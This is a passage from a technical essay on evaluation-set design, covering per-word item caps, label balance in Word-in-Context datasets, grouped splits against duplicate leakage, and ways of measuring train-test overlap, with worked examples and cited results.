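A designer with too few words could allow three or even ten items per word and still have a usable test if *r* is low, but the cap should be close to one if *r* is high. *r* is easy to estimate from a trial run with several items per word, and a rough estimate is enough. Qiu found that the simple formula underestimated the increase in the spread of the maths scores by 13 to 21%, mainly because the comparison sets used a large share of the available templates and so varied unusually little.

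High values of *r* also occur outside maths. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on maintaining industrial equipment, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Its average *r* across 30 models was .90, so roughly 40 questions provided as much information as one independent question, and the benchmark's effective size was about 130 questions.

Researchers who inherit such a benchmark can at least report the right margin of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which account for similarity between results in the same group. The clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, and 1.88 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which has the same maths questions in several languages. This correction becomes unreliable when there are few groups. In Qiu's test with ten templates, a related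 method resampled whole templates, and its 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time. A test with 20 target words might have a similar problem.

Grouping can matter less when researchers compare two models on the same items. If both models often get "club" items wrong, the difficulty largely cancels out, and grouping matters to the extent that the difference between the models varies from word to word. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured this on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice benchmark, with school and university subjects as the groups. For nine pairs of closely ranked models, the median *r* of the differences was .001. But the groups had about 859 items each, so even this correlation nearly doubled the variance. For one pair, whose gap came mostly from particular subjects, the variance was more than 31 times as large.

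A strict cap also makes results for individual words almost useless. Zhou and colleagues could show that the larger Llama 3 model, when it explained its answers but had no list of senses, got 95% of the "java" items right and only 58% of the "club" items. That comparison isn't possible with WiC, where most test words have a single item.

### What a cap does about memorisation

Consider a model that has no skill at the task but remembers the usual label of each target word from training. Let *s* be the share of test items whose target word occurs in training, and let *a* be the model's accuracy on those items. It guesses on the others and gets half of them right, so its total score is

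*sa* + (1 − *s*) × 0.5 = 0.5 + *s*(*a* − 0.5)

About 36% of WiC's test words also occur as target words in training. If these words account for the same share of test items, a model that relied only on memory for words and guessed on the rest would score at most 68%, well below the 80.5% that people reached. It would score 68% only if its remembered labels were always right (*a* = 1). The score would be about 57% if they were right 70% of the time, and 50% if each word's labels were evenly mixed.

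The number of test items per word does not appear in this formula. Suppose a model has learned to answer "different meaning" for "bed". If the test set had 50 items about "bed", mostly with that label, the model would get many correct answers from remembering one word. The cap limits this gain to three correct answers. But if items about other remembered words replace the removed ones, the model gains just as much on average. The cap only stops the score from depending heavily on a few words.

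The cap may still lower *s*, because words with many example sentences are the most likely to have items left over for training, and without a cap they would also take up more of the test set. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados did not compare their split with an uncapped one, so the size of the cap's effect on the overlap and the scores is unknown.

A designer could also cap the number of training items per word, so that a model has less chance to learn each word's usual label. But a model can exploit even one training item per word. If 87% of all possible items about a word have the same label, a model that remembers one training item and repeats its label will be right about 77% of the time (.87² + .13²), because the training and test items will either both have the common label or both have the rare one. With many training items per word, it would be right 87% of the time. A cap of one therefore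 removes only about a quarter of the model's gain over guessing, and it also removes most of the training data.

### The balance of labels within each word

The value of *a* depends mainly on how evenly the labels are mixed within each word. Neither a cap on items per word nor the equal number of the two labels in each WiC set controls this.

Dictionary examples easily produce words whose items all have the same label. A word with one sense and three example sentences can yield only "same meaning" pairs, while a word with three senses and one example for each can yield only "different meaning" pairs. In an extreme case, Raganato and colleagues used a Persian lexical database that had only one example per sense. They could not generate any "same meaning" items automatically and had to ask an annotator to group the sentences. WiC's removal of subtle sense distinctions may have made the imbalance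 worse for some words, because a word whose senses are all similar can lose its "different meaning" items and keep its "same meaning" ones.

Liu, McCarthy and Korhonen (2021), in *Measuring Context-Word Biases in Lexical Semantic Datasets*, measured the mixture with label entropy. If a proportion *p* of a word's items has the label "same meaning", the entropy is

*H* = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

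A word with only one label has an entropy of 0. Four items split three to one between two labels give .56, and an even split gives the maximum, .69. (Their paper does not state the base of the logarithm, but the results fit natural logarithms.) They averaged the entropy over the words in each training set, leaving out words that occur only once, which always have an entropy of 0.

In *AM2iCo*, Liu, Ponti and colleagues (2021) tested how much a model gains from such an imbalance. They trained a multilingual version of the language model BERT on several datasets in the WiC format. One model received the complete items, and another received only the target words, without the sentences. The table shows their accuracies alongside the entropies.

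| Dataset | Label entropy | Target word only | Complete item |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL-WiC, German | .21 | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| MCL-WiC, English | .30 | 53.4% | 83.3% |
| WiC | .40 | 55.2% | 67.1% |
| AM2iCo, English and Chinese | .54 | 49.0% | 79.8% |

The German part of XL-WiC is the clearest failure. A person who saw only the target word would have to guess, but BERT scored 80.0% from the word alone and only one point higher when it also saw the sentences. People who read both sentences agreed with the labels only 74% of the time. Liu, McCarthy and Korhonen traced the problem to the training labels, where on average 87% of a word's items had the same label.

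Some of that 87% is due to the small number of items per word. If a word has two items and each label is chosen by a coin flip, the labels match half the time, so the more common label covers 75% of the items on average. The expected entropy is then .35, so XL-WiC's .21 is clearly lower than random labels would give. WiC's .40 is less remarkable, because random labels would give .35 for words with two items and .48 for words with three.

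Having few items per word did not protect XL-WiC from shortcuts. Its German training set has 48,042 items for 23,213 words, or about two per word, which is a lower ratio than in WiC's training set. One item has the surname "Starke" as its target word, with a Mr Starke in one sentence and a Mrs Starke in the other, and is labelled "same meaning". If the dictionary lists only one sense for a surname, every item for that surname will have this label, and a model can learn the label from a single training example.

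The overlap between the sets also raised the word-only score. Raganato and colleagues found that multilingual BERT scored 81.9% on German items with seen target words, 70.1% on those with unseen ones and 81.6% overall, which implies that roughly 97% of test items had a seen word. With *s* = .97, the formula for memorisation gives a word-only score of 80% if *a* is about .81. Remembered labels therefore only had to be right about four times in five, which is plausible when words lean as heavily to one label as these do. The 70.1% on unseen words suggests that the model had also learned something about comparing sentences, or found cues in them that do not depend on the word.

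For WiC, the same calculation with *s* = .36 gives an *a* of about .64. This probably overestimates the effect of memory alone, because a model may also learn general rules from the target words, for example that verbs have one label more often than nouns do. Liu, McCarthy and Korhonen divided BERT's gain from the word alone by its gain from the complete item, measuring both gains from the score of a model that saw no input. The ratio was .90 for XL-WiC and .47 for WiC. The WiC ratio is high partly because BERT gained so little from the complete items. In the table, the same ratio is about .30 for a different version of BERT.

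MCL-WiC, another dataset in the WiC format, shows that low entropy does not always lead to a high word-only score. Its labels are less mixed than WiC's, yet the target word alone was slightly less useful for predicting them. This may be because few of its test words occur in training, or because words that mostly have one label in training do not in the test set. Entropy describes only the training set, so designers also need to run a model on the target words alone.

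Liu, Ponti and colleagues built AM2iCo from Wikipedia links, treating two uses of a word as having the same meaning if they link to the same page. For each target word, they included roughly as many "same meaning" as "different meaning" items, which a cap on the number of items does not ensure. Given only the target words, BERT scored 49.0% on the English-Chinese items and 50.0% on the English-German ones, no better than guessing.

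The rule reduces the number of items because it excludes words with only one kind of pair. It is safest to apply it within each set. Otherwise, a word's positive and negative pairs can end up in different sets, which makes a memorising model's score too low. This may have happened with the Baroni dataset.

Balancing the labels within each word also works without a cap on the number of items. In Zhou and colleagues' dataset, each word's items are split equally between the two labels, including the 824 items for "java". A model that always gives the same answer for a word therefore scores 50%, although having only 20 words makes the scores imprecise.

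Adding items later can upset the balance. Liu, Ponti and colleagues later added items to AM2iCo in which the two target words differ, such as "Apollo" in one sentence and "NASA" in the other, to penalise models that compare only the sentences, which also worked on WiC. But these items are all labelled "different meaning", and a model can often recognise them from the two words. With the new items, which make up about a quarter of the dataset, BERT's score from the words alone rose from 49.0% to 61.6% for Chinese and from 50.0% to 66.9% for German.

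## Keeping repeated contexts and items out of the test set

Balanced labels stop a model from answering by the target word alone, but it can still remember a sentence or a whole item from training. The usual protection is a grouped split, in which designers group items that share something, such as the same text, and place each group entirely in one set. They must first decide what counts as the same, because repetition comes in four degrees that need different checks.

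| What the sets share | How to detect it | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| An identical item | Compare whole items, ignoring case, punctuation and order | Items that reuse only part of the text |
| A context with a new question | Compare each sentence or passage separately | Edited versions of the context |
| A near-duplicate | Measure similarity and set a threshold | Versions that differ by more than the threshold allows |
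| A source, such as a patient or an original post | Use records of where each item came from | Links that nobody recorded |

### Finding the repeats

Exact copies are the easiest to find. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a well-known archive of time series, computes a hash for each series. A hash is a short code calculated from the data, so identical series have the same hash. Text needs cleaning first, since a capital letter or an extra space changes the hash. The two sentences in each WiC pair also need to be sorted, so that a reversed copy matches.

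Copies can be very common in data from the web. *Scoring, Not Learning* (2026) describes a collection of product photos in which one picture may appear under several file names. A random split of the files left 60.5% of the test photos with a pixel-identical copy in training. A model recognised 43.8% of the products in the test photos that had such a copy and 28.7% of the products in the rest. It still failed on many of the copied photos, perhaps partly because the same picture can appear under two different cheese names.

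Finding repeated contexts requires comparing the splits sentence by sentence, because a search for identical items misses a context that reappears with a different question, such as the glass-of-water sentence paired with a new sentence. In question answering, questions often reappear too, sometimes reworded. Memorizing repeated sentences does not always help a model. In WNLI, a small set of sentence pairs, training sentences tend to reappear in the development set with the opposite label.

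Finding near-duplicates requires a measure of similarity. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a set of photos of data-centre hardware, uses a perceptual hash, which changes little when the picture changes little. Two pictures count as near-duplicates if their hashes differ in at most 6 of 64 bits. The leakage rate, the share of test pictures whose group of near-duplicates also occurs in training, was 75% for a random split and zero for a split that kept each group together.

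The zero follows from how the split was built, so similar pictures may remain in different groups. The builders formed each group by comparing pictures with one central picture, so two pictures can differ by a single bit and still belong to different groups. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) avoids this by putting A, B and C in one group if A resembles B and B resembles C. However, this can make groups very large. In *HistGramBench* (2026), a benchmark of historical mathematical diagrams that links whole books in a similar way, one group holds 669 of the 2,507 test figures.

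A perceptual hash can also miss resemblances that matter for the task. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, examined a benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages that models sort into 16 types, such as letters and invoices. They counted two copies of the same form as near-duplicates even if people had filled them in differently, because the layout largely reveals the type. They searched for such pairs by comparing the pages' visual details and text. In a hand-judged sample, every pair the method flagged was a true match, but it found only 82.9% of the true matches. It found a match in the training set for 35.2% of the test pages, and the real share is probably higher because the method misses some matches.

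Trained models scored 1.8 to 4.2 points lower on the test pages without a detected match than on the whole test set. Those pages might have been harder, so Larson and Leach also ran models that had never trained on the benchmark. The scores of six of these changed by only −0.6 to +1.4 points, which suggests that the matches had helped the trained models. Four language models that read only the text were a less clear control, because their scores changed by −2.6 to +0.3 points.

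Items from the same source may not look alike. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) reports on a public collection of brain scans in which 35.6% of the test images had a near-duplicate in training. But 97% of the test images with patient records (296 of 305) came from patients who also had scans in the training data. Removing both kinds of overlap left 48.3% of the test set, which may still include shared patients, because most images could not be matched to a record. When records are missing, *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* marks a split as "unknown" instead of assuming that it is clean.

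### Purchases that organisations repeat

Organisations buy the same things again and again, so their purchase records contain a lot of repeated text. Gupta (2026) used such records in *Spend Classification Without Leakage* to measure the effect of a grouped split. The task is to read a short description, such as "MISC PLUMBING SUPPLIES BLDG 4", and choose a code from a standard list of goods and services. Gupta has an interest in the subject, having founded the company that develops SpendSide, a commercial program for this task, but the main experiments use public data.

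One dataset has 343,484 lines from California's purchase orders, with a median length of 19 characters. The other has 914,683 lines from purchases that Washington State agencies made on Amazon, with full product titles. At the most detailed level, the California lines have 13,399 different codes and the Washington lines have 2,629.

Gupta split each dataset using four different methods. The table gives the results for Washington at the finest level. The lookup copies the code of the training line with the most similar words, and DistilBERT is a small language model that Gupta trained on the task.

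| Split | What the test set contains | Test lines with a seen description | Lookup | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Lines chosen by chance | 61.2% | 87.5% | 87.1% |
| Grouped | Descriptions absent from training | 0% | 79.5% | 83.0% |
| By time | Later purchases | 27.2% | 81.3% | 84.9% |
| By supplier | Suppliers absent from training | 41.9% | 83.5% | 85.8% |

In California's random split, 60.7% of the test lines also appeared in training. These figures ignore case, punctuation and extra spaces, but that makes little difference, since 54.7% of the California test lines and 60.6% of the Washington ones had an exact copy in training. Gupta deliberately left the repeats in the time and supplier splits because agencies buy the same items again and different sellers offer the same product, so a system in use would also receive repeats.

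On California's random split, a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each word, scored 56.0% on seen descriptions and 31.9% on novel ones. Its overall score of 45.9% is the weighted average from the formula in the first section, with a seen share of 58.2%. That share is slightly lower than 60.7% because Gupta trained on at most 200,000 lines.

The lookup's gap shrank from 23.8 to 19.1 points when Gupta compared descriptions by their sentence embeddings, vectors that represent meaning, instead of by their words. DistilBERT had a gap of 24.4 points. Gupta did not test a large language model, which might have learned what many of the products are during its earlier training.

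### Why grouping costs less than the gap

The grouped split lowered naive Bayes's score by 5.1 points, from 45.9% to 40.8%. The score would have fallen by 14 points, to 31.9%, if naive Bayes had done as badly on all descriptions as on the novel ones. Gupta gives two reasons for the smaller drop. Grouping removes identical descriptions but leaves similar ones and shared brand names, which still help. It also makes the training set more varied.

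The kind of purchase probably matters as well. Under a random split, a description with many copies almost always has one in training, so the test descriptions that are absent from training are mostly rare ones. The grouped test set also contains common purchases, with all their copies. These may be easier for a model even when the exact description is new, because common purchases tend to have common codes, which have many other examples in training.

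Suppose naive Bayes gets 31.9% of the rare descriptions right under both splits. To reach 40.8% overall on the grouped split, it must then get about 47% of the other lines right without a copy in training, compared with 56% with one. By this rough calculation, the copies would account for about 9 points of the 24-point gap, and the difference between common and rare purchases would account for the other 15.

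In a random split, the gap between a model's scores on seen and novel items is poor evidence of how much the model gains from memory. Comparing its scores on a random split and a grouped split gives better evidence, although the training sets also differ.

The figure to quote depends on the use. The 40.8% estimates accuracy on new descriptions when some of them will recur often. The 31.9% is closer to what a buyer could expect on the odd items that remain once all the familiar ones have codes.

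How much a score drops from a random split to a grouped one depends on the model, so no single correction can turn a random-split score into a grouped-split score. On the California data, the lookup dropped 8.6 points, DistilBERT dropped 3.4, and a classifier that compares each line with the average of the training lines for each code dropped 1.3.

### A difference that the random split hid

On Washington's random split, the lookup scored 87.5% and DistilBERT 87.1%. Gupta points out that a buyer who saw only these scores would have no reason to pay for the hardware to run a language model. On the other three splits, DistilBERT beat the lookup by 2.3 to 3.6 points.

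The scores on seen and novel descriptions explain the tie. The lookup did better on seen descriptions (95.9% against 92.5%), where it only had to find the copy, while DistilBERT did better on novel ones (78.5% against 73.9%). The random split contained enough copies for the two advantages to cancel out. The lookup with sentence embeddings beat DistilBERT on the random split (88.7% to 87.1%) but lost to it on the grouped one (81.2% to 83.0%).

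Gupta trained DistilBERT only once for each split, so the exact margins are uncertain. In the California data, naive Bayes scored highest on all four splits, but DistilBERT's lead over the word-based lookup grew from 0.7 points on the random split to 5.9 on the grouped split.

### Identical texts with different labels

Repeated text also reveals inconsistent labels. If two lines have the same description but different codes, a model that sees only the description must get at least one of them wrong. The best it can do is to choose the most frequent code for each description. Gupta turns this into an upper limit on accuracy:

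ceiling = (1/*N*) Σₜ max꜀ *n*(*t*, *c*)

Here *N* is the number of lines, and *n*(*t*, *c*) is the number of lines with description *t* and code *c*. Suppose ten lines have the description "office supplies", and six of them have one code, three another and one a third. These lines contribute at most six correct answers.

The ceiling is 79.4% for California and 98.4% for Washington. In California, only 9.8% of distinct descriptions have conflicting codes, but they make up 47.6% of the lines. Some conflicts arose because buyers disagreed, and others because the state kept only the first code when an order had several. Full product titles like Washington's are less ambiguous, which may be why the lookup got 95.9% of Washington's seen descriptions right but only 53.0% of California's.

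No real model is likely to reach the ceiling, because the formula counts every description that occurs once as a correct answer. The ceiling is still useful for spotting impossible claims. A score of 85% on the California data at this level would have to come from extra information, a different selection of lines or a mistake. The builders of any benchmark with repeated items could calculate and report the ceiling without running a model.

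### A check against human reviewers

Gupta compared the benchmark with SpendSide's results at three organisations. SpendSide first looks for matches among items the organisation has already coded and uses its model only for the rest, so the model mostly deals with novel descriptions. In one month, reviewers judged 1,084 of the model's suggestions and accepted 351 unchanged, or 32.4%. On novel descriptions from California, naive Bayes scored 31.9% and the lookup with sentence embeddings scored 34.8%.

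The match is striking but weak evidence. The same person built the benchmark and the product, and nobody else checked the figures. The three organisations' acceptance rates spanned about nine points. Each organisation also has its own list of categories, so the task may have been easier or harder than choosing among California's 13,399 codes, and the agreement could be partly luck.

The same program shows that repeated text can help in practice. The share of lines with a code rose from about half to over 98%, mostly because the program matched lines to the organisations' own earlier records. Like the dictionary publisher in the first section, these customers want a system that retains what it has seen. A grouped split measures only how well the model handles text it has not seen before.

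### Items made from other items

Designers often make new items by rewording, cutting up or combining old ones, and a search for similar text can miss the links between them.

In *WiC-TSV*, Breit, Revenko and colleagues (2020) turned WiC's noun items into a task where the model sees one sentence and must decide whether the target word has a given sense in it. A definition, a broader category or both describe the sense. To make these items, they looked up the word's sense in each WiC sentence and split every pair into two items. If the pair was labelled "same meaning", they kept the correct sense with each sentence and labelled both items "true". If it was labelled "different meaning", they swapped the two senses and labelled both items "false".

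The item about "bed" would pair the river sentence with the definition of the furniture and the glass-of-water sentence with the definition of a riverbed, so each definition would occur once. The item about "window" would pair two sentences with the same definition, a stretch of time. Anyone could therefore predict many of the answers by counting how often each sense occurs. A sense is probably correct if it occurs an even number of times and probably wrong if the number is odd.

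Breit and colleagues kept only one half of each pair, which removed the cue but also discarded half of the possible items. Putting both halves in the same set would have left the cue in place, because it can be found by counting within the test set.

Even a good similarity check can miss reworded copies. In *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) examined 149,195 social-media posts and 113,081 altered copies. The copies were made by swapping in synonyms and deleting random words, to enlarge the smaller classes. After a random split, a standard check for near-duplicates flagged 29.1% of the test records. Tracing each copy to its original showed that 50.2% of the test records came from the same post as a training record. Among the test records that the similarity check would have kept, 30.0% still did.

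The check missed these because changing a few words can bring a pair below its threshold. It compares all sequences of five consecutive words and flags two posts if they share at least 80% of the sequences found in either. A 50-word post has 46 such sequences. Replacing one word in the middle changes five of them, so the two versions share 41 of 51 distinct sequences, just over 80%. Replacing two words that are well apart leaves 36 of 56, or 64%, so the check doesn't flag the pair.

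Boulila and colleagues fixed this by splitting the original posts first. They then added the altered copies of training posts to the training set and discarded the copies of development and test posts. In the new test set, the similarity check flagged only 0.37% of the posts. The dataset did not record which post each copy came from, so they assumed each came from the most similar original in its class, and some of these matches may be wrong.

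The new split also showed how little independent data some classes had. The schizophrenia class had 35,000 records, but only 500 were original posts. Its test records fell from 3,500 to 75.

Boulila and colleagues also describe a study by Hammad and Rababah in which cutting posts into segments and duplicating items before the split gave an F1 of about .96. The F1 fell to .67 when Hammad and Rababah split the original posts first and duplicated only training items.

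The links can be even harder to see in text built from templates. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a dataset for judging how urgent a patient's message is, written in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. A program generated 330,000 messages by adding greetings, times and closing lines to 165 phrases. In an earlier version of the dataset, one split had no identical messages in training and evaluation, but all 114,321 evaluation messages contained a phrase that also occurred in training.

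Some phrases are also part of longer ones, so training a model on the longer phrase exposes it to all of the shorter one. Bayizere therefore put two phrases in the same group if one contained the other, or contained all its words in the same order.

This still separated phrases describing the same complaint from different points of view. A patient's "I have a fever and a rash all over my body" and a relative's version of it share only 40% of their words in Kinyarwanda, below the 85% that the dataset's near-duplicate check requires. Almost every complaint with both versions ended up in two groups. Only the author's list of which phrases belonged to which complaint could connect them. A designer who received the phrases without that list would probably have reported no overlap between the splits.

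It is therefore safest to collect the original texts, link those that share a source, assign each group to a set, and only then make altered or combined items within each set. Designers also need to record where each derived item came from, because the text alone may not show it. They should report the number of independent originals as well. One of Bayizere's evaluation sets had 17,942 messages but only nine different phrases, and all the messages in the "routine" class came from a single phrase.

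WiC does not fit this rule neatly, because each item combines two sentences. Shared sentences link all the possible pairs for a word, so a strict grouped split would confine each target word to one set. The WiC splits instead leave out the connecting pairs, which keeps the sentences apart while allowing a word to appear in both sets, but loses data. If a word has four sentences and the test set uses two of them as an item, only the pair formed by the other two can go into training, and the other four possible pairs are lost.

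### When the number of repeats predicts the label

Repetition can be a shortcut even if the model is never given the repeated text. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*. They used Quora Question Pairs, a dataset of pairs of questions from the website Quora, labelled by whether the two questions have the same meaning. They gave a classifier only three numbers for each pair: how often each question occurs in the dataset, and how many other questions appear in pairs with both. It reached 79.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A neural network given the text of the questions reached 82.6%.

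The cue seems to come from how the builders balanced the labels. Their first sample had too many pairs with the same meaning, so they added pairs of related questions with different meanings. Zhang and colleagues suspect that many of the added questions occur only a few times, which would make a rare question a sign that the two questions in a pair differ in meaning.

They also tested whether a network trained on the text alone picks up this pattern. They paired each of the 517,970 distinct training questions with itself and had the trained network score the pairs. Both questions in each pair have the same meaning, but the network tended to give lower scores when the question had occurred only once. It had never received the counts, so it must have linked something in the wording of those questions to the label "different".

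A grouped split prevents a model from remembering how often a test question occurred in training. However, someone could still count how often each question occurs in the test set. The model may also have learned what rare questions typically look like, and that knowledge would still work on new questions.

For existing datasets, Zhang and colleagues propose giving each item a weight. If the two labels should be equally common, the weight is

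*w* = 1 / *P*(label | counts)

where *P* is the estimated probability of the item's label given its three numbers. Suppose that 90 of 100 pairs with similar counts have the same meaning. Each of these gets a weight of 1/.9, and each of the ten exceptions gets a weight of 1/.1. Both labels then have a total weight of 100, so the counts no longer help to predict the label. The price is precision, because the score now depends heavily on ten items. By Kish's formula for unequal weights, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², the 100 pairs are worth only about 36 equally weighted ones.

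WiC's ban on repeated sentences in its development and test sets avoids the problem more simply, because every count there is one.

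## Measuring overlap between training and test sets

Designers who allow some sharing between the training and test sets often report it as a single percentage, called the overlap. But "overlap" can refer to several different quantities, and six invented items in the WiC format are enough to show that these can have different values.

| Set | Target word | Contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Training | bed | a river bed / a hotel bed |
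| Training | air | air from the window / fresh mountain air |
| Test 1 | bed | make the bed / the ocean bed |
| Test 2 | bed | a river bed / a double bed |
| Test 3 | window | air from the window / a kitchen window |
| Test 4 | club | swing a club / join the club |

Unlike WiC, this toy dataset repeats two training contexts in the test set, so that the measures have something to find.

### Counting words and counting items

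The simplest measures use only the target words. Let *V*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ and *V*ₜₑₛₜ be the sets of distinct target words in the training and test data. Vertical bars denote the size of a set, and ∩ denotes the members that two sets share.

share of distinct test words seen = |*V*ₜₑₛₜ ∩ *V*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ| / |*V*ₜₑₛₜ|

The test words are "bed", "window" and "club". Only "bed" is also a target word in training, so one third of the test words overlap with the training targets.

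share of test items with a seen word = (test items whose target word is in *V*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ) / (all test items)

Two of the four test items are about "bed", so this share is 50%. It is the *s* in the formula for a memorising model, because accuracy is an average over items.

Both figures also depend on what counts as seen. The word "window" is not a target word in training, but it occurs in a training context. If any occurrence counts as seen, the figures rise to two thirds of the words and three quarters of the items.

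### Comparing the texts

An *n*-gram is a sequence of *n* consecutive words.

*n*-gram overlap = (test *n*-grams that also occur in training) / (all test *n*-grams)

In the toy dataset, 17 of the 25 single words in the test contexts (68%) also occur in the training contexts, but only 5 of the 17 two-word sequences (29%) do. Very common words account for part of the difference. Leaving out "a", "the" and "from" lowers the single-word figure to 50%.

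Jaccard similarity and containment compare one test item with one training item. Let *A* be the set of distinct words in the test item and *B* the set in the training item. *A* ∪ *B* is the set of words that appear in either item.

Jaccard similarity = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

containment = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A*|

Test 2 has "a", "river", "bed" and "double", and the training item about "bed" has "a", "river", "bed" and "hotel". They share three of the five distinct words, so the Jaccard similarity is .60. Three of the four test words occur in the training item, so the containment is .75. The two measures differ most when the texts differ in length. If all five words of a short test sentence occur in a training passage with 100 distinct words, the containment is 1 and the Jaccard similarity is .05. Containment is therefore better at finding a sentence copied from a longer passage, although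 a long passage will contain many of the words in an unrelated sentence too.

Nearest-neighbour similarity finds the most similar training item for each test item and averages the results over the *n* test items:

nearest-neighbour similarity = (1/*n*) Σᵢ maxⱼ sim(*t*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ)

Here *t*ᵢ is a test item, *r*ⱼ is a training item, and sim can be any measure of similarity. A common choice is the cosine similarity of word counts, leaving out very common words. Test 1 has "bed" twice and "make" and "ocean" once each, while its nearest training item has "bed" twice and "river" and "hotel" once each. The dot product is 4 and both vectors have length √6, so the cosine is 4/6, or .67. The same two items have a Jaccard similarity of only .14, because they share one word out of seven.

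| Test item | Target word seen | Two-word sequences seen | Best Jaccard | Best containment | Best cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bed) | yes | 0 of 4 | .14 | .25 | .67 |
| 2 (bed) | yes | 2 of 4 | .60 | .75 | .83 |
| 3 (window) | no | 3 of 5 | .50 | .67 | .62 |
| 4 (club) | no | 0 of 4 | .13 | .20 | 0 |
| Whole test set | 50% of items, 33% of words | 29% | .34 | .47 | .53 |

The overlap for this split ranges from 29% to 75%, depending on the measure. The measures also rank the test items differently. Test 3 repeats an entire training context and is much closer to training than Test 1 by Jaccard similarity, but Test 1 is closer by cosine similarity.

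None of these measures uses the labels. The word "bed" has two different meanings in the training item, so a model that repeats the label "different meaning" gets Tests 1 and 2 right. If an annotator had labelled the training item wrongly, a model that repeated its label would get both tests wrong, but no figure in the table would change.

### What WiC's 36% means

Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados report that 36% of the target words in WiC's test set also occur as target words in training. This is a share of distinct words, like the 33% in the toy dataset, so the share of test items whose target word occurs in training may be different.

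The published sizes limit the possible share of test items that have a seen word. About 426 of the 1,184 test words are seen, and the test set has 1,400 items, 216 more than it has words. If all the extra items are about unseen words, about 426 items (30%) have a seen word. If they are all about seen words, about 642 items (46%) do. The maximum score for a model that only remembers labels and otherwise guesses is therefore between about 65% and 73%. The 68% ceiling in the section on caps assumed that the share of items with a seen word equals the share of words that are seen.

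The 36% overlap figure also counts a word with one training item the same as a word with forty, and it doesn't reflect how each word's labels are mixed. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados conclude that the low overlap and the ban on repeated contexts together make WiC extremely hard for systems that rely on pattern matching. The percentage alone can't establish that, because memorizing a word's training labels doesn't help when they are evenly mixed.

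### Similarity and scores

An average similarity is easily mistaken for the share of test items that also appear in training, which can be much lower. In *Memorization vs. Generalization*, Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021) computed nearest-neighbour cosine similarities for several datasets, including BC2GM, where a model has to find gene names in text. They describe the gene names in the training and test sets as having a 70% overlap, but this figure is the average similarity, which counts "E2F family members" and "E2F family members (1-5)" as a perfect match. Only 2,308 of the 6,331 gene names in the test set (36%) have an exact match in training. The similarity of the surrounding texts was 33%.

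Elangovan and colleagues' clearest evidence that overlap can raise scores comes from AIMed, a dataset about protein interactions. Each item is a sentence with two marked proteins, and the model decides whether the sentence describes an interaction between them. A sentence that names several proteins can produce several items, identical except for the markers. They compared a random split, which spreads these items across the training and test sets, with a grouped split, which keeps all items from one document together. The table gives the nearest-neighbour similarity for each split and the F1 of BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text.

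| Split of AIMed | Single words | Two-word sequences | Three-word sequences | BioBERT's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 97.0% | 82.3% | 73.2% | 77.9 |
| Grouped by document | 67.1% | 36.1% | 20.8% | 64.4 |

Two other models lost 13 and 14 points. Single-word similarity remained fairly high after the grouping, probably because papers about proteins share a vocabulary, while three-word similarity fell by more than two thirds. Three-word sequences are therefore better than single words for detecting copied sentences.

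For the other datasets, Elangovan and colleagues kept the existing split and scored the test items in bands by their similarity to the training data. On ChEMU, where the task is to find the names of chemicals in patents, BERT's F1 rose from 85.6 on items with similarity between .25 and .5 to 96.7 on items at .75 or above. On SST-2, where a model judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive, accuracy rose from 85.0% in the lowest band to 96.8% in the highest, but those bands contain only 1.1% and 3.5% of the test sentences. When Elangovan and colleagues instead formed four groups of equal size, accuracy stayed between 92.8% and 94.1%, so similarity made little difference for most of SST-2.

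Similar items can also have different labels. The SST-2 training set contains "good movie", and the test set contains "it's still not a good movie". This pair has a similarity of 100% because the measure ignores common words, apparently including "not". A model that copied the training label would get the test sentence wrong.

Similarity bands can differ in ways unrelated to memorization. On BC3ACT, where models classify texts by whether they concern protein interactions, F1 rose from 56.4 to 63.0 as similarity to the training set increased, while accuracy fell from 85.8% to 77.5%. Elangovan and colleagues point out that positive items were on average more similar to the training set. A band with more positive items tends to have a higher F1 even if the model is no better at the task. For example, a model that labels every item positive gets a higher F1 when more of the items are positive.

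### Repeated questions and repeated answers

In question answering, a test question and its answer can each recur in the training set. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) measures both. A test question has answer overlap if a training question has the same answer. It has question overlap if one of those training questions is also a paraphrase of it, such as "who does max voice in a goofy movie" for "who plays max voice in a goofy movie".

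In Natural Questions, a benchmark of questions that people typed into a search engine, 63.6% of the test items had answer overlap. Annotators who checked 1,000 test items found question overlap in 32.5%. A search for identical questions would have found none, so reasonable checks can give very different results for the same split.

Lewis and colleagues then scored several systems separately on each stratum, a group of test items with the same kind of overlap. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions. Fusion-in-Decoder and RAG search Wikipedia before answering, while T5-11B and BART are language models that answer without searching. The lookup finds the most similar training question and copies its answer.

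| System | All questions | Question seen | Only answer seen | Answer not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| Lookup | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |

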